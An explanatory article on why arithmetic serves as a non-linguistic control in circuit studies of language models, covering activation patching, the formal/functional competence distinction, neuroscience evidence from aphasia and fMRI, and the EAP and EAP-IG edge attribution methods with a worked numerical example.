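# Arithmetic as a non-linguistic control task in circuit studies of language models

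## Circuits, task types and the idea of a control

In circuit studies of language models, arithmetic serves as a non-linguistic control task. A circuit is a small part of a model that can reproduce, on its own, what the whole model does on one task. Researchers extract circuits for several tasks, such as choosing the right verb form or recalling a capital city, and compare them to find out whether a model handles grammar with the same parts it uses for facts or reasoning. Nearly all of those tasks are written as English sentences, so two circuits may share parts only because both tasks involve reading a sentence. A sum such as "25 + 3 =" needs no sentence, so comparing its circuit with the others helps check whether sentence reading explains the shared parts.

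Circuit studies belong to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations of its internal components. Most of the evidence on arithmetic as a control comes from two studies. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, found circuits for ten tasks in five models and added bare sums as a check. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, also compared ten tasks in five models, but built most of them around arithmetic.

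### From prompt to answer

A language model takes in text and scores every possible next token, which is often a whole word and sometimes part of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error in predicting each token in a huge body of text from the tokens before it.

Numbers are an awkward case because models tokenize them differently. Hanna and colleagues point out that Llama-3 keeps any number of up to three digits as one token, Gemma-2 splits numbers into single digits, and other models use groups of two digits. Given "25 + 3 =", Llama-3 can therefore produce the whole answer, 28, in one prediction. Gemma-2 would have to output "2" and then "8", and the "2" alone would not show whether it had added 3 or 4. Circuit methods work best when a model can finish the task in one prediction, so Hanna and colleagues ran their bare sums only on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.

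The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept at each position in the prompt. In every layer, each attention head and MLP layer takes the total so far as input and adds its output to it. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, which are simple feed-forward networks) transform the information at each position separately.

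The model has to produce the answer to the sum at the last token, the equals sign. The residual stream there starts as the vector for "=" and holds no information about 25 or 3. Attention heads have to bring in information about the two numbers and the plus sign before the MLP layers at that position can use them together. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at that position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability, and a model that can add gives "28" the highest.

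### What a circuit is

Each component receives the sum of everything added before it, so every earlier component feeds directly into it. Researchers draw this as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers, plus the input at one end and the logits at the other. An edge is the path by which one node's output reaches another. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which makes a little over a thousand nodes and at least half a million edges. Most of these edges matter very little to any one arithmetic problem.

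Kisako and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph that is sufficient for a target behaviour. Hanna and colleagues also require that the subgraph be minimal, that the model fail at the task when the subgraph is disabled, and that it still perform the task when everything else is disabled.

The requirement of sufficiency addresses a weakness in older work, where researchers broke a part of the model and watched whether performance fell. Hanna and colleagues object that this kind of damage shows at most that a part is necessary. One can wreck a model's arithmetic without having found all the parts that do the arithmetic. Setting a component's output to zero is worse still, because it can push the model into a state it never enters in normal running, which harms its performance on everything, including arithmetic. In a sufficiency test, researchers leave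 only the candidate circuit working properly, disrupt the rest, and see whether the model still gets 28.

Circuits need to be small because the whole model trivially passes the sufficiency test, and because large circuits would overlap whatever the tasks were. Two circuits that each contained 60% of a model's edges would share at least 20% of all the edges. Real circuits are far smaller: those found by Hanna and colleagues contained, on average across five models, 0.71% of the edges for verb agreement and 0.99% for naming a country's capital. In practice, a circuit only has to reproduce most of the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance, because recovering the rest would have added many edges with hardly any effect.

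### How a pair of prompts exposes a circuit

To find out which parts of a model are involved in computing a sum, researchers pair the prompt with a similar one that has a different answer. The original is called the clean prompt and the other the corrupted prompt. For "25 + 3 =", the corrupted prompt keeps the operator and changes the numbers, for example "41 + 6 =". The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

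The model runs on the corrupted prompt, and the researchers record what every component puts out. Then they run the clean prompt, but at a chosen edge they put in the recorded value from the other run. This swap is called activation patching. If "28" stays as far ahead of "47" as before, that edge carries nothing that tells the two sums apart. If the lead shrinks, it does. (Half a million such tests would take too long, so both studies estimate each edge's effect from gradients.)

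Researchers test a whole candidate circuit the same way, by swapping the values on every edge outside it. Nearly all of the model then behaves as though the prompt were "41 + 6 =", and only the circuit's edges carry values from "25 + 3 =". If "28" still scores higher by nearly the original margin, the circuit is sufficient. Hanna and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example that uses an invented noun. The prompt "First, there was one trult. Now, there are two" should continue with "trults", and the corrupted prompt swaps the one and the two. The logit of "trults" minus that of "trult" is 3.51 on the clean prompt and −2.41 on the corrupted one. With clean values inside the circuit and corrupted values everywhere else, the difference is 3.29, so the circuit keeps almost all of the gap.

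A circuit is specific to the contrast used to find it, so the choice of twin partly decides what the circuit contains. Both sums have a plus sign, so a component that only detects addition gives much the same output on both. Swapping that output changes almost nothing, and the component is left out of the circuit. It would have been included if the twin had been "25 - 3 =".

### Formal and functional competence

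The tasks are based on a distinction from cognitive science. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) argue that people too easily mistake fluent language for thought, and they divide linguistic competence into two kinds to keep language and thought separate.

Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities, including which strings could be words, which words can fill which slots, and how words combine into sentences. Their example is "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", where the verb has to be "are" because it agrees with "dogs" rather than with the nearer singular noun "bedroom". Functional competence covers the abilities that someone needs to do things with language but that are not specific to language. They pick out four domains: formal reasoning (which includes logic and mathematics), world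 knowledge, situation modelling (keeping track of people and objects as a story unfolds) and social reasoning.

"Formal" in "formal competence" refers to linguistic form. Formal reasoning, despite its name, is a functional ability, so doing a sum is a functional task.

Circuit studies need tasks with a checkable next token for each competence. In one formal task, the model sees "The keys on the cabinet" and should prefer "are" to "is". In one functional task, it sees "France, whose capital," and should output "Paris". Hanna and colleagues report that Llama-3 gets 92% and 97% of such items right, respectively. This accuracy matters because a model that fails a task may have no circuit for it. Some tasks are harder to classify. Completing "Roses are a type of" with "flower" counts as formal under this scheme because it depends on word meaning, but other researchers would class it as world knowledge.

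Mahowald and colleagues based the split between formal and functional competence on evidence from the human brain, and suggested that models which use language as people do might need separate mechanisms for formal competence. Hanna and colleagues predicted from this that if a model has such a separation, its circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another and not at all with its circuits for functional tasks.

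### The sentence-form confound

They found a small but nonzero overlap between formal and functional circuits. It is hard to say where the overlap comes from, because there is an obvious candidate for a confound, a second factor that varies along with the one under study and could produce the same result.

To continue either "The keys on the cabinet" or "France, whose capital," a model has to join tokens into words, keep track of their order, work out which noun the rest depends on, and output a word that fits. The France prompt is meant to test geography, but a model that couldn't interpret "whose" would struggle to answer "Paris". The circuit for that prompt may therefore include some grammatical machinery. If so, finding part of the subject-verb agreement circuit inside it would not be evidence that recalling capitals and matching verbs to subjects draw on a common ability. Hanna and colleagues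 raise this worry about their own functional tasks.

Comparing clean and corrupted prompts only partly removes general language processing from a circuit. "France, whose capital," and "Italy, whose capital," are the same kind of phrase, so processing that is identical for both cancels. But a component that links "whose" to the noun before it would pass on something about France in one run and Italy in the other. Its output differs, so it stays in the circuit, although its function is to parse the phrase. A circuit must also run in unbroken paths from the input tokens to the logits, so it can include general-purpose processing along the way.

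Wording can create a misleading separation between circuits as well as a misleading overlap. Sums use digits and operators, while agreement prompts use words. If their circuits shared very little, the difference in vocabulary might be the reason, rather than the difference in ability. Kisako and colleagues designed their tasks with this kind of problem in mind.

### What a control task can settle

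A control task changes the suspected cause and keeps everything else as similar as possible. With human subjects, researchers can sometimes pose a functional task in pictures. A text-only model accepts only tokens, so the nearest equivalent is a string of symbols that does not form a sentence. Hanna and colleagues used all of the following prompts.

| Prompt | Expected next token | Competence | Sentence form? |
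|---|---|---|---|
| The keys on the cabinet | are | formal | yes |
| France, whose capital, | Paris | functional | yes |
| The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18 | 43 to 99 | functional | yes |
| 1842 < 18 | 43 to 99 | functional | no |
| 25 + 3 = | 28 | functional | no |

If sentence form causes the overlap, then the overlap between the circuits for the sum and for agreement "should disappear", as Hanna and colleagues put it, except for the few edges that even randomly built circuits have in common. If the sum instead overlaps with agreement about as much as the functional tasks posed in sentences do, that counts against the confound, since the sum contains no sentence. It would still not establish a shared ability, because machinery that runs on every prompt, whatever the content, would produce the same result.

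A persisting overlap is also easier to interpret than a vanishing one. Unlike the France prompt, the sum is not a sentence and requires calculation rather than recall, so if the overlap fell, either difference could be responsible. The "1842 < 18" row is useful because it requires the same comparison as the sentence about the war and differs only in form.

Kisako and colleagues vary ability and notation separately. To change only the notation, they pose the same calculation in figures ("2 * 1 + 3") and in words ("two times one plus three"). To change only the ability, they give the model the same expression in figures and have it spell the expression out instead of calculating it. If ability decides which circuit a model uses, the two calculations should have similar circuits, and calculating and spelling out should have different ones. If the notation of the input decides, the pattern should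 reverse. The calculations appear inside a short English frame, "The answer to ... is", so the design controls for vocabulary but does not remove the sentence.

Removing the sentences from a task can change the task. In one of the functional tasks that Hanna and colleagues simplified this way, Mary and John go to the store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". The version without sentences is a list of names in which the model must repeat the one that has occurred only once. As they acknowledge, this no longer tests the commonsense knowledge that people seldom give things to themselves. Arithmetic avoids this problem because sums are ordinarily written without sentences.

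## Why arithmetic was chosen as the control

Researchers who study language models chose arithmetic over other text without sentences, such as phone numbers or chess notation, partly because neuroscientists had already used it for much the same purpose. For more than twenty years, neuroscientists have compared language with arithmetic, in patients with brain damage and in brain scans, to find out whether people need language to think. Kisako and colleagues interpret the evidence as mostly favouring a separation between the two, with some exceptions. This work gave circuit researchers both a control task and a prediction that a model organised like a human brain should use different parts for grammar and arithmetic.

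### How neuroscientists locate the language network

The language network is the set of brain regions that respond more to language than to other structured input such as mathematics, music or computer code. Neuroscientists find it with a localizer, a scan that compares brain activity in two conditions and keeps the regions where it differs. In the version that Fedorenko and colleagues used in 2010, people read sentences and lists of pronounceable nonwords in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Both conditions involve looking at strings of letters, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. Regions that are reliably more active for sentences than for nonwords count as language regions.

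The result depends heavily on the comparison condition. Older studies often compared reading with looking at a cross on the screen. These tasks differ in many ways besides language, so the comparison probably also picked out regions that do non-linguistic work. Researchers who then tested those "language regions" on sums could find a response that had nothing to do with language.

Hanna and colleagues summarise neuroscience findings on the brain regions that the nonword comparison picks out. These regions respond about equally to syntax and word meaning, whether people read, listen or speak, and they lie in similar places for speakers of different languages. They don't overlap with regions for perception, movement, cognitive control or reasoning about other people's minds. Mahowald and colleagues' concept of formal competence corresponds closely to these regions, which is why it includes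 word meaning as well as grammar.

After locating the language regions, researchers give the same person another task and measure how strongly those regions respond. Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011), in *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain*, did this to resolve conflicting evidence. Some patients with brain damage had lost language but kept other abilities, or the reverse, while scans of healthy people had seemed to show that language shares regions with arithmetic, cognitive control and music. The researchers located the language regions in each participant, then measured how those regions responded to tasks testing those three abilities and working memory. The regions responded little or not at all to any of the four.

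The exception was a region in the left middle frontal gyrus, which did respond to the non-linguistic tasks, according to Fedorenko's *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* (2014). The same tasks also strongly activated a second, general-purpose system, parts of which lie very close to the language regions in the left frontal lobe. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) found both kinds of tissue inside Broca's area, which Paul Broca named as the seat of speech in 1861. This probably explains much of the earlier conflict, because the borders vary from person to person, and averaging many brains on one common map can merge two neighbouring regions into one that seems to respond to both sentences and sums.

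### Patients who could calculate but not follow a sentence

A brain scan shows which regions are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. Brain damage gives better evidence of that. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men in their fifties with large left-hemisphere lesions and severe agrammatic aphasia, a loss of grammar in both understanding and producing language. The men still understood many single words, each matching 57 to 66 of 66 written words to the right picture. But given "The man killed the lion", they couldn't reliably choose between a picture of that event and one of the lion killing the man.

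The researchers then looked for the same skill in arithmetic. Swapping the numbers in 59 − 13 changes the answer, just as swapping the two nouns in the lion sentence changes its meaning. An embedded clause resembles an expression in brackets. Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. Selected scores are below, with the men identified by their initials.

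| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken reversible sentences (of 100, chance 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written reversible sentences (of 100, chance 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Judging whether a written sentence is grammatical (of 40, chance 20) | 26 | 35 | 21 |
| Addition (of 20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Multiplication (of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Subtraction with the numbers in either order (of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
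| Expressions with brackets (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

All three men handled order in subtraction far better than order in sentences. Together they made 52 errors on the bracket expressions, but only seven came from working left to right. They also didn't seem to calculate in number words. Every problem was in digits, and S.A. and S.O. made almost no mistakes with digits but many with spoken and written number words.

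S.O. provides the weakest evidence that arithmetic is separate from grammar. He had been a university professor with advanced mathematical training, and he scored 35 out of 40 on the grammaticality test, well above chance, so he had kept some grammar. S.A. and P.R. scored no better than chance on that test but still calculated well. Although there were only three patients, one clear case is enough to show that an adult can do exact arithmetic with very little working grammar.

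Varley and colleagues give two explanations for their patients' scores. Adults may have separate mechanisms for structure in language and in mathematics, or they may have one shared mechanism that the patients can still access for arithmetic, but not for sentences, after brain damage. The scores fit both explanations, and it's hard to tell them apart in people because the causal evidence comes from chance injuries or fairly coarse magnetic stimulation. Researchers studying circuits have better access to a model's components. If a model had one shared mechanism with two routes into it, the same components should appear in both the arithmetic and language circuits.

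Evidence from the patients also can't show how people learn arithmetic. Varley and colleagues accept that number words, and perhaps grammar, help children learn mathematics, although they note that some people with developmental language impairments are still good at mathematics.

### Mathematics in healthy brains

Injured brains may reorganise, so the patients' skills could reflect years of compensation. In *Thought Beyond Language*, Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2012) looked for the same split in 21 healthy volunteers, using a design similar to that of the later circuit studies. They wrote 64 pairs of statements, all in words. Half concerned who did what to whom, such as "Z was paid X by Y" and "It was X that Y paid Z". The other half concerned quantities, such as "X minus Y is greater than Z" and "Z plus Y is smaller than X". On some trials the volunteers judged whether the two statements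 meant the same, and on others only whether both were grammatical. Subtracting brain activity during the second task from activity during the first should remove the activity due to reading.

Judging whether statements about people were equivalent raised activity in the left frontal and temporal language regions. Judging algebraic statements about quantities caused no significant increase in any of those regions, but it did raise activity in parietal areas on both sides of the brain, around the intraparietal sulcus, that earlier studies had linked to number. The algebra was also harder (78% correct against 84%, and about 1.3 seconds slower), so if both judgments relied on language, the algebra should have increased activity in language regions at least as much as the statements about people did.

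The baseline limits this result because checking grammar is itself a language task. Monti and colleagues showed that algebra relies on the language regions no more than a grammar check does, so those regions could still be involved to some extent. They rightly conclude only that language regions do not contribute to algebraic reasoning beyond reading and understanding the statements.

Studies of professional mathematicians extend the result to advanced mathematics. The first, *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2016), tested algebra, analysis, geometry and topology. Fifteen mathematicians and 15 other people of the same academic standing listened to 72 high-level mathematical statements (*How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, Scientific American). All four fields activated a network of prefrontal,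 parietal and inferior temporal regions on both sides of the brain that did not overlap with the classical language regions.

The same pair reviewed three such fMRI studies in *Cortical circuits for mathematical knowledge* (2018). They reject the idea that mathematicians use language areas to do mathematics, and the idea that mathematics is stored with history and geography as general knowledge. They followed this with *A distinct cortical network for mathematical knowledge in the human brain* (2019). Kisako and colleagues report that the later experiments ruled out several other explanations. The mathematical network responded whether a statement was easy or hard, whether or not it contained logical operators, and whether the mathematicians remembered the answer or worked it out.

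### The case for a shared mechanism

The main theoretical argument against separating language from arithmetic is that both are recursive, meaning a rule can apply to its own output. In "The man saw the boy who kicked the ball", one clause sits inside another and could contain a third. In 2 × (5 − 3), one calculation sits inside another. In both cases a person has to work out the inner part and use the result in the outer one. Monti and colleagues trace the argument to Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch, who proposed in 2002 that language and number rely on the same recursive computation, and suggested that it evolved from a process specific to one domain into a general one. Other researchers have proposed that the left inferior frontal gyrus, which includes much of Broca's area, builds hierarchical structure for language, music and action.

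Some brain scans support this. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Computation of Hierarchical Tree Structures in Mathematics* (Nakai and Sakai, 2014) started from a measure of the complexity of a sentence's tree structure, which had predicted activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus in the pair's earlier work on sentences. When people solved arithmetic problems that required recursive computation, the same gyrus was active, as were the parietal areas usually linked to number. This conflicts less with Fedorenko's results than it may seem to, because Broca's area, which lies in this gyrus, contains both language-specific and general-purpose tissue. The activity could come from either, and only a localizer run on the same people would show which.

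Behavioural evidence avoids that anatomical problem. People process a structure more easily when they have just met the same structure, an effect called syntactic priming. Kisako and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Nakai and Okanoya that found this effect between sentences and arithmetic expressions. For example, "Cat (deeply sleeps)" and "2 + (3 * 1)" both group their last two elements first. If one can prime the other, they must share some processing, which might be a system for syntax or something more general, such as a habit of grouping items in a sequence in a certain way. Kisako and colleagues based two of their tasks on this parallel.

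Some kinds of arithmetic also seem to depend on language more than others. The review *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes studies in which a left frontal region and the angular gyri were more active during exact calculation than during approximation. It also describes a scan of 28 adults in which the angular gyrus was most active on problems they reported answering from memory. One explanation is that people store multiplication tables as strings of words. Varley and colleagues found little support for this, since the two patients with damage to the angular gyrus did better at multiplication than the one without.

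However, three patients can't show what usually happens. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* describes a strong relationship between language and exact number skills after brain damage, and therefore recommends that therapists treat the two together. The findings are compatible because exact arithmetic and language often fail together, but an adult can lose most of one and keep the other.

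The idea of a separate language network has also drawn more general criticism. Hanna and colleagues mention Murphy and Woolnough, who argued in 2024 that this research relies too heavily on fMRI evidence of selectivity, meaning that a region responds more to one kind of input than to others. A region can respond weakly to sums and still contribute to them. The same year, Forkel and Hagoort questioned the distinction between formal and functional language use. If the critics are right, brain research would give no reason to expect a model to keep grammar and sums apart. Arithmetic would still work as a control, because it depends on sums containing no sentences, not on how the human brain is organised. Hanna and colleagues state that they make no claim about the brain.

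### Arithmetic, algebra and word problems

The human evidence covers several kinds of mathematics, and only some of it concerns arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues distinguish arithmetical computation, such as (2 + 3) * 4, from algebra, such as (a + b) * c, and from mathematical problem solving, such as a word problem. Varley's patients and Fedorenko's participants did arithmetic. Monti's volunteers did algebra without numerals, and Amalric and Dehaene's mathematicians judged statements about advanced mathematics. The last two studies therefore support a general split between language and mathematics, but they provide little evidence about how people add numbers such as 25 and 3.

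The brain may process arithmetic and algebra differently. *Mathematical Logic in the Human Brain* (Friedrich and Friederici, 2013) compared algebraic and arithmetic expressions with identical underlying structure and found that the kind of content changed activity in different parts of a network linking frontal and parietal regions. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Algebra dissociates from arithmetic in the brain semantic network*. Understanding the principles of arithmetic may also differ from applying them. According to the review of arithmetical cognition, one fMRI study found that principles activated left temporal and inferior frontal regions more than computation did, while computation activated the intraparietal sulcus more.

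Word problems can't serve as a non-linguistic control because they are made of sentences. A problem that begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" requires the solver to work out from the text which numbers to combine before combining them. Overlap between a word-problem circuit and a grammar circuit could come from either step. Bare computation is the most suitable control of the three kinds.

### The practical advantages of sums

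Fedorenko's participants also did tasks involving music, working memory and cognitive control, and the language network responded little to those as well. A text-only model can't listen to music, though. It also can't do the standard Stroop test, one of the cognitive control tasks, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, because plain text doesn't show colour. But a sum is easy to type and takes only a few tokens.

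Sums also suit the method of matched prompts. "25 + 3 =" has one right answer, while many verbs could follow "The keys on the cabinet". Researchers can also generate nearly as many matched pairs as they like, because there are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, and any two of those sums with different answers can serve as a clean and a corrupted prompt. Tasks about countries have only around 200 countries to draw on. Kisako and colleagues used 500 pairs for each of their tasks.

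The same sum can also be written in digits, in number words, as a word problem or as a line of code. Few other abilities can be tested in so many formats. A question about the capital of France, for example, can be reworded but is still a sentence.

Another reason Kisako and colleagues give is that functional tasks usually combine several subtasks. To answer 6 + 2 * 5, a model has to read the symbols, work out that the multiplication comes first, and then calculate. With arithmetic, a researcher can test each step separately, whereas it would be much harder to separate reading "France" from recalling "Paris". The spelling-out task tests reading, and another task can ask only which part the model should calculate first. If the circuit for the whole sum overlaps with a grammar circuit, these simpler tasks can help show which step is responsible.

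### What "non-linguistic" can mean for a language model

Arithmetic can be called non-linguistic in people because brain regions outside the language network can do the work. Varley and colleagues note that human infants and non-human primates can perceive quantities, so this ability does not depend on language. In adults, regions around the intraparietal sulcus respond to quantity in several forms, including digits, number words and counted sounds or objects. Older children and adults add symbols and calculation procedures to this system.

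A language model starts with nothing comparable. It learned arithmetic from textbooks, web pages, code and other text, with the same training objective that taught it grammar and without ever counting anything. Digits are tokens, as words are, and the same attention heads and MLP layers process both. Kisako and colleagues cite research suggesting that the amount of arithmetic and code in the training data can substantially change a model's abilities.

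"Non-linguistic" can therefore only mean that a sum is posed without sentences, because in a broad sense the whole model is a language system. This narrow meaning is enough to test whether sentence form causes the overlap between circuits. But separate circuits for sums and grammar wouldn't by themselves show that the model has anything like the human system for quantities.

A localizer subtracts the response to nonwords from the response to sentences, so it keeps what sentences have in common. In a circuit study, the clean and corrupted prompts share much of that, so it cancels out. The circuit for subject-verb agreement is therefore closer to a mechanism for choosing between "is" and "are" than to a language network. Little overlap between it and the circuit for a sum is weaker evidence of a general split between language and arithmetic than a localizer would give. This is one reason some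 researchers have applied a localizer directly to a model's units.

Current language models are also interesting partly because they have no built-in module for grammar or numbers. In people, a separation between language and arithmetic could reflect evolution, anatomy or experience, which are hard to isolate from one another. If a model's circuits for the two are separate, the separation must have come from training on text or from general properties of the architecture.

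## How the circuit for a sum is extracted

Researchers extract the circuit for a sum by comparing it with a second sum. Kisako and colleagues pair a clean prompt such as "2 * 12 + 3", which equals 27, with a corrupted prompt such as "13 - 4 + 9", which equals 18. They estimate how much each edge in the model contributes to preferring 27 over 18, keep the edges that contribute most, and test whether those edges alone preserve the preference.

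### Building the pair

The full prompts are "The answer to 2 * 12 + 3 = is" and "The answer to 13 - 4 + 9 = is". Every expression has three numbers and two operators. The first number is between 0 and 20, and the other two are between 0 and 50. The operators are plus, minus and times, and the researchers discard any expression whose answer is negative or is 200 or more.

Kisako and colleagues match the number of tokens in four versions of each pair because the same expressions also appear in tasks that use number words. For example, "two times twelve plus three" and "thirteen minus four plus nine" have five words each. They filter the pairs separately for each model family because tokenizers differ, so models from different families may get different sums.

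Two prompts of equal length can have different kinds of token at the same position. Llama-3 tokenizes both expressions as number, operator, number, operator, number. A model that splits numbers into digits tokenizes them as "2 * 1 2 + 3" and "1 3 - 4 + 9", ignoring spaces. Both have six tokens, but the second is a times sign in one and a digit in the other. A component that only distinguishes digits from operators would behave differently in the two runs, and could enter the circuit without doing any arithmetic.

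The first operator also changes in this pair, from times to minus, so a component that just reads the operator can stay in the circuit. Hanna and colleagues (2026) kept the operator the same. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) pairs each sum with a random one, such as "226 - 68 =" with "21 + 17 =", so the operator can also vary there. All three groups call the result an arithmetic circuit, but Hanna and colleagues' circuit should contain less of the machinery for reading operators.

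### Scoring the answer

At the last token of the prompt, "is", the model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit. Kisako and colleagues measure how far the right answer is ahead of the answer to the other sum:

m = logit(27) − logit(18)

If the model can do both sums, m is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. Using the difference cancels the effect of any component that raises both answers equally, such as one that favours numbers in general.

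*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced the extraction method that both main studies use. The paper favours logits over probabilities when a task has a single right answer, as a sum does, because earlier work had reported that probabilities can hide components that push against the right answer. For "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", every ending from 42 to 99 is right. Logits have no common scale, so adding up 58 of them would not make sense, and the paper adds up probabilities for that task instead.

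Llama-3.1-8B got 96.0% of the sums right, but Gemma-2-2B got only 66.6%. Some of what a method finds in Gemma-2-2B may therefore belong to computations that produce wrong answers. Nikankin and colleagues avoid this problem by using only prompts the model completes correctly.

### When the first token is only a digit

In Llama-3, the logit for 27 tests the whole answer, but Gemma-2 outputs one digit at a time. Kisako and colleagues score only the first token of an answer, so for Gemma-2 the metric becomes the logit of "2" minus the logit of "1". They discard pairs whose answers start with the same token, as 27 and 21 would in Gemma-2. This keeps the two answers distinguishable, but in Gemma-2 the metric still tests only the first digit of the sum.

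In the example pair, 2 * 12 is 24, so a model that never added the 3 would still put "2" ahead of "1". The token "1" is even less informative, because it begins 111 of the 200 whole numbers from 0 to 199. Gemma-2's accuracy of 66.6% probably has the same limitation, so its accuracy on complete answers could be lower.

Kisako and colleagues also used three sizes of Qwen3 but don't state how it splits numbers into tokens. It very probably splits them into single digits, as earlier Qwen models and Gemma-2 do. If so, only one of their five models, Llama-3.1-8B, was scored on complete answers to the sums written in figures. But the researchers list four tasks whose answers can take several tokens in Qwen3-8B, and these sums aren't among them. That is hard to reconcile with single-digit splitting, because 27 would then take two tokens.

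Scoring only the first token is a problem for sums in number words in every model, since the first token of "twenty-seven" gives at most the tens. Kisako and colleagues tested whether this scoring had distorted the results. They rescored their existing circuits on complete answers, using the average log-probability per token of the right answer minus the same average for the other answer. The results for sums in words changed little, but the circuits had still been extracted using first-token scores, and the test didn't cover sums in figures.

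Nikankin and colleagues choose numbers and answers that each of their models encodes as a single token, so every prompt has four tokens: a number, an operator, another number and the equals sign.

### The effect of one edge

The most direct way to find the important edges is to patch them one at a time with their values from the corrupted run. The resulting change in the metric is the edge's indirect effect:

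IE = m(clean prompt, this edge corrupted) − m(clean prompt)

If 27 leads 18 by 6 and the swap reduces that lead to 4.9, the indirect effect is −1.1. A positive value means the edge was reducing the right answer's lead.

Each measurement takes a separate run of the model. GPT-2 small, which researchers often use to test circuit methods, already has 32,491 edges. On Llama-3 8B with 500 pairs, the direct method would take at least 250 million runs for one task.

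One solution is to test fewer, larger parts. Nikankin and colleagues patched whole attention heads and MLP layers at each position. In Llama-3 8B this takes about 4,200 swaps per prompt (32 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP layer, at four positions), few enough that they could run every swap instead of estimating its effect. They scored each swap by averaging the relative rise in the probability of the other sum's answer and the relative fall in the probability of the right one. But patching a whole head changes what every later component receives from it, so the result doesn't show which connections mattered.

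### Estimating every edge at once

To keep the detail of edges without the cost, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP replaces the experiment on each edge with a linear estimate. Since a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, corrupting the edge from component u to component v changes v's input by exactly the difference between u's two outputs. The gradient at v gives the rate at which the metric changes as v's input changes. The estimate multiplies the two:

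estimated IE of edge u→v = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥm

Here zᵤ is u's output on the clean prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇ᵥm is the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.

One forward pass on each prompt gives every component's output, and one backward pass per pair gives the gradient at every component. Each edge then requires only a multiplication. For 500 pairs, this takes 1,500 passes instead of 250 million.

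The estimate is exact only if the metric is linear in v's input, and neural networks contain many nonlinearities. The most serious errors occur when the gradient is near zero. If a later part of the model is already so strongly active on the clean prompt that a small change makes no difference, EAP gives the edge a score of almost zero, even though replacing the edge's whole value would reduce the lead of 27 considerably.

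The 2024 paper by Hanna and colleagues addresses this with integrated gradients, a technique that other researchers had developed for measuring how much each part of an input matters. Their method, EAP-IG, measures the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt and uses the average:

estimated IE of edge u→v = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · average of ∇ᵥm over the blended prompts

The method blends the token embeddings of the two prompts. Halfway between the prompts, the third token of the expression in Llama-3 is a vector midway between the embeddings of "12" and "4", which matches no real token. The model can still process this vector, and the gradient there may be large where the gradient on the clean prompt is near zero.

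### A worked edge

The numbers in this example are invented, and the vectors have two entries instead of the thousands in a real model. The example uses an edge from an attention head to a later MLP layer. On the clean prompt, 27 is ahead of 18 by 6, and on the corrupted prompt it is behind by 4.

The head outputs (2.0, 1.0) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1.5) on the corrupted one, so corrupting the edge changes the MLP layer's input by (−1.5, 0.5). The gradient on the clean prompt is (0.2, −0.4). EAP therefore estimates the effect as −1.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.5. When the researchers corrupt the edge, the lead falls from 6 to 4.9, an actual effect of −1.1, which is more than twice the size of EAP's estimate.

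EAP-IG with five steps repeats the calculation on blended prompts. Each step uses the same change in the head's output but a different gradient.

| Share of clean prompt in the blend | Gradient at the MLP layer | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | (0.8, −0.6) | −1.5 |
| 40% | (1.0, −0.8) | −1.9 |
| 60% | (0.6, −0.6) | −1.2 |
| 80% | (0.4, −0.6) | −0.9 |
| 100% | (0.2, −0.4) | −0.5 |
| Average | (0.6, −0.6) | −1.2 |

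The average of −1.2 is close to the true −1.1. The last row before the average is plain EAP, which is EAP-IG with a single step. (Kisako and colleagues print a slightly different formula, whose blends start at the fully corrupted prompt and stop one step short of the clean one.) The researchers then average each edge's score over all the pairs in the dataset.

Five steps is few for integrated gradients, which usually uses 20 to 300. Hanna and colleagues found in 2024 that as few as three steps gave similar circuits on the tasks they tried, and they used five to leave a margin. Kisako and colleagues also use five, and extraction takes about five GPU-hours per model and task.

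### How good the estimates are

EAP was less accurate in a test on a real model than in the invented example. Syed and colleagues compared its scores with the results of actual patching in a small model that completes Python documentation, and the correlation was weak (R² = 0.27). On average, EAP estimated the effects at about twice their true size, whereas the error above was an underestimate.

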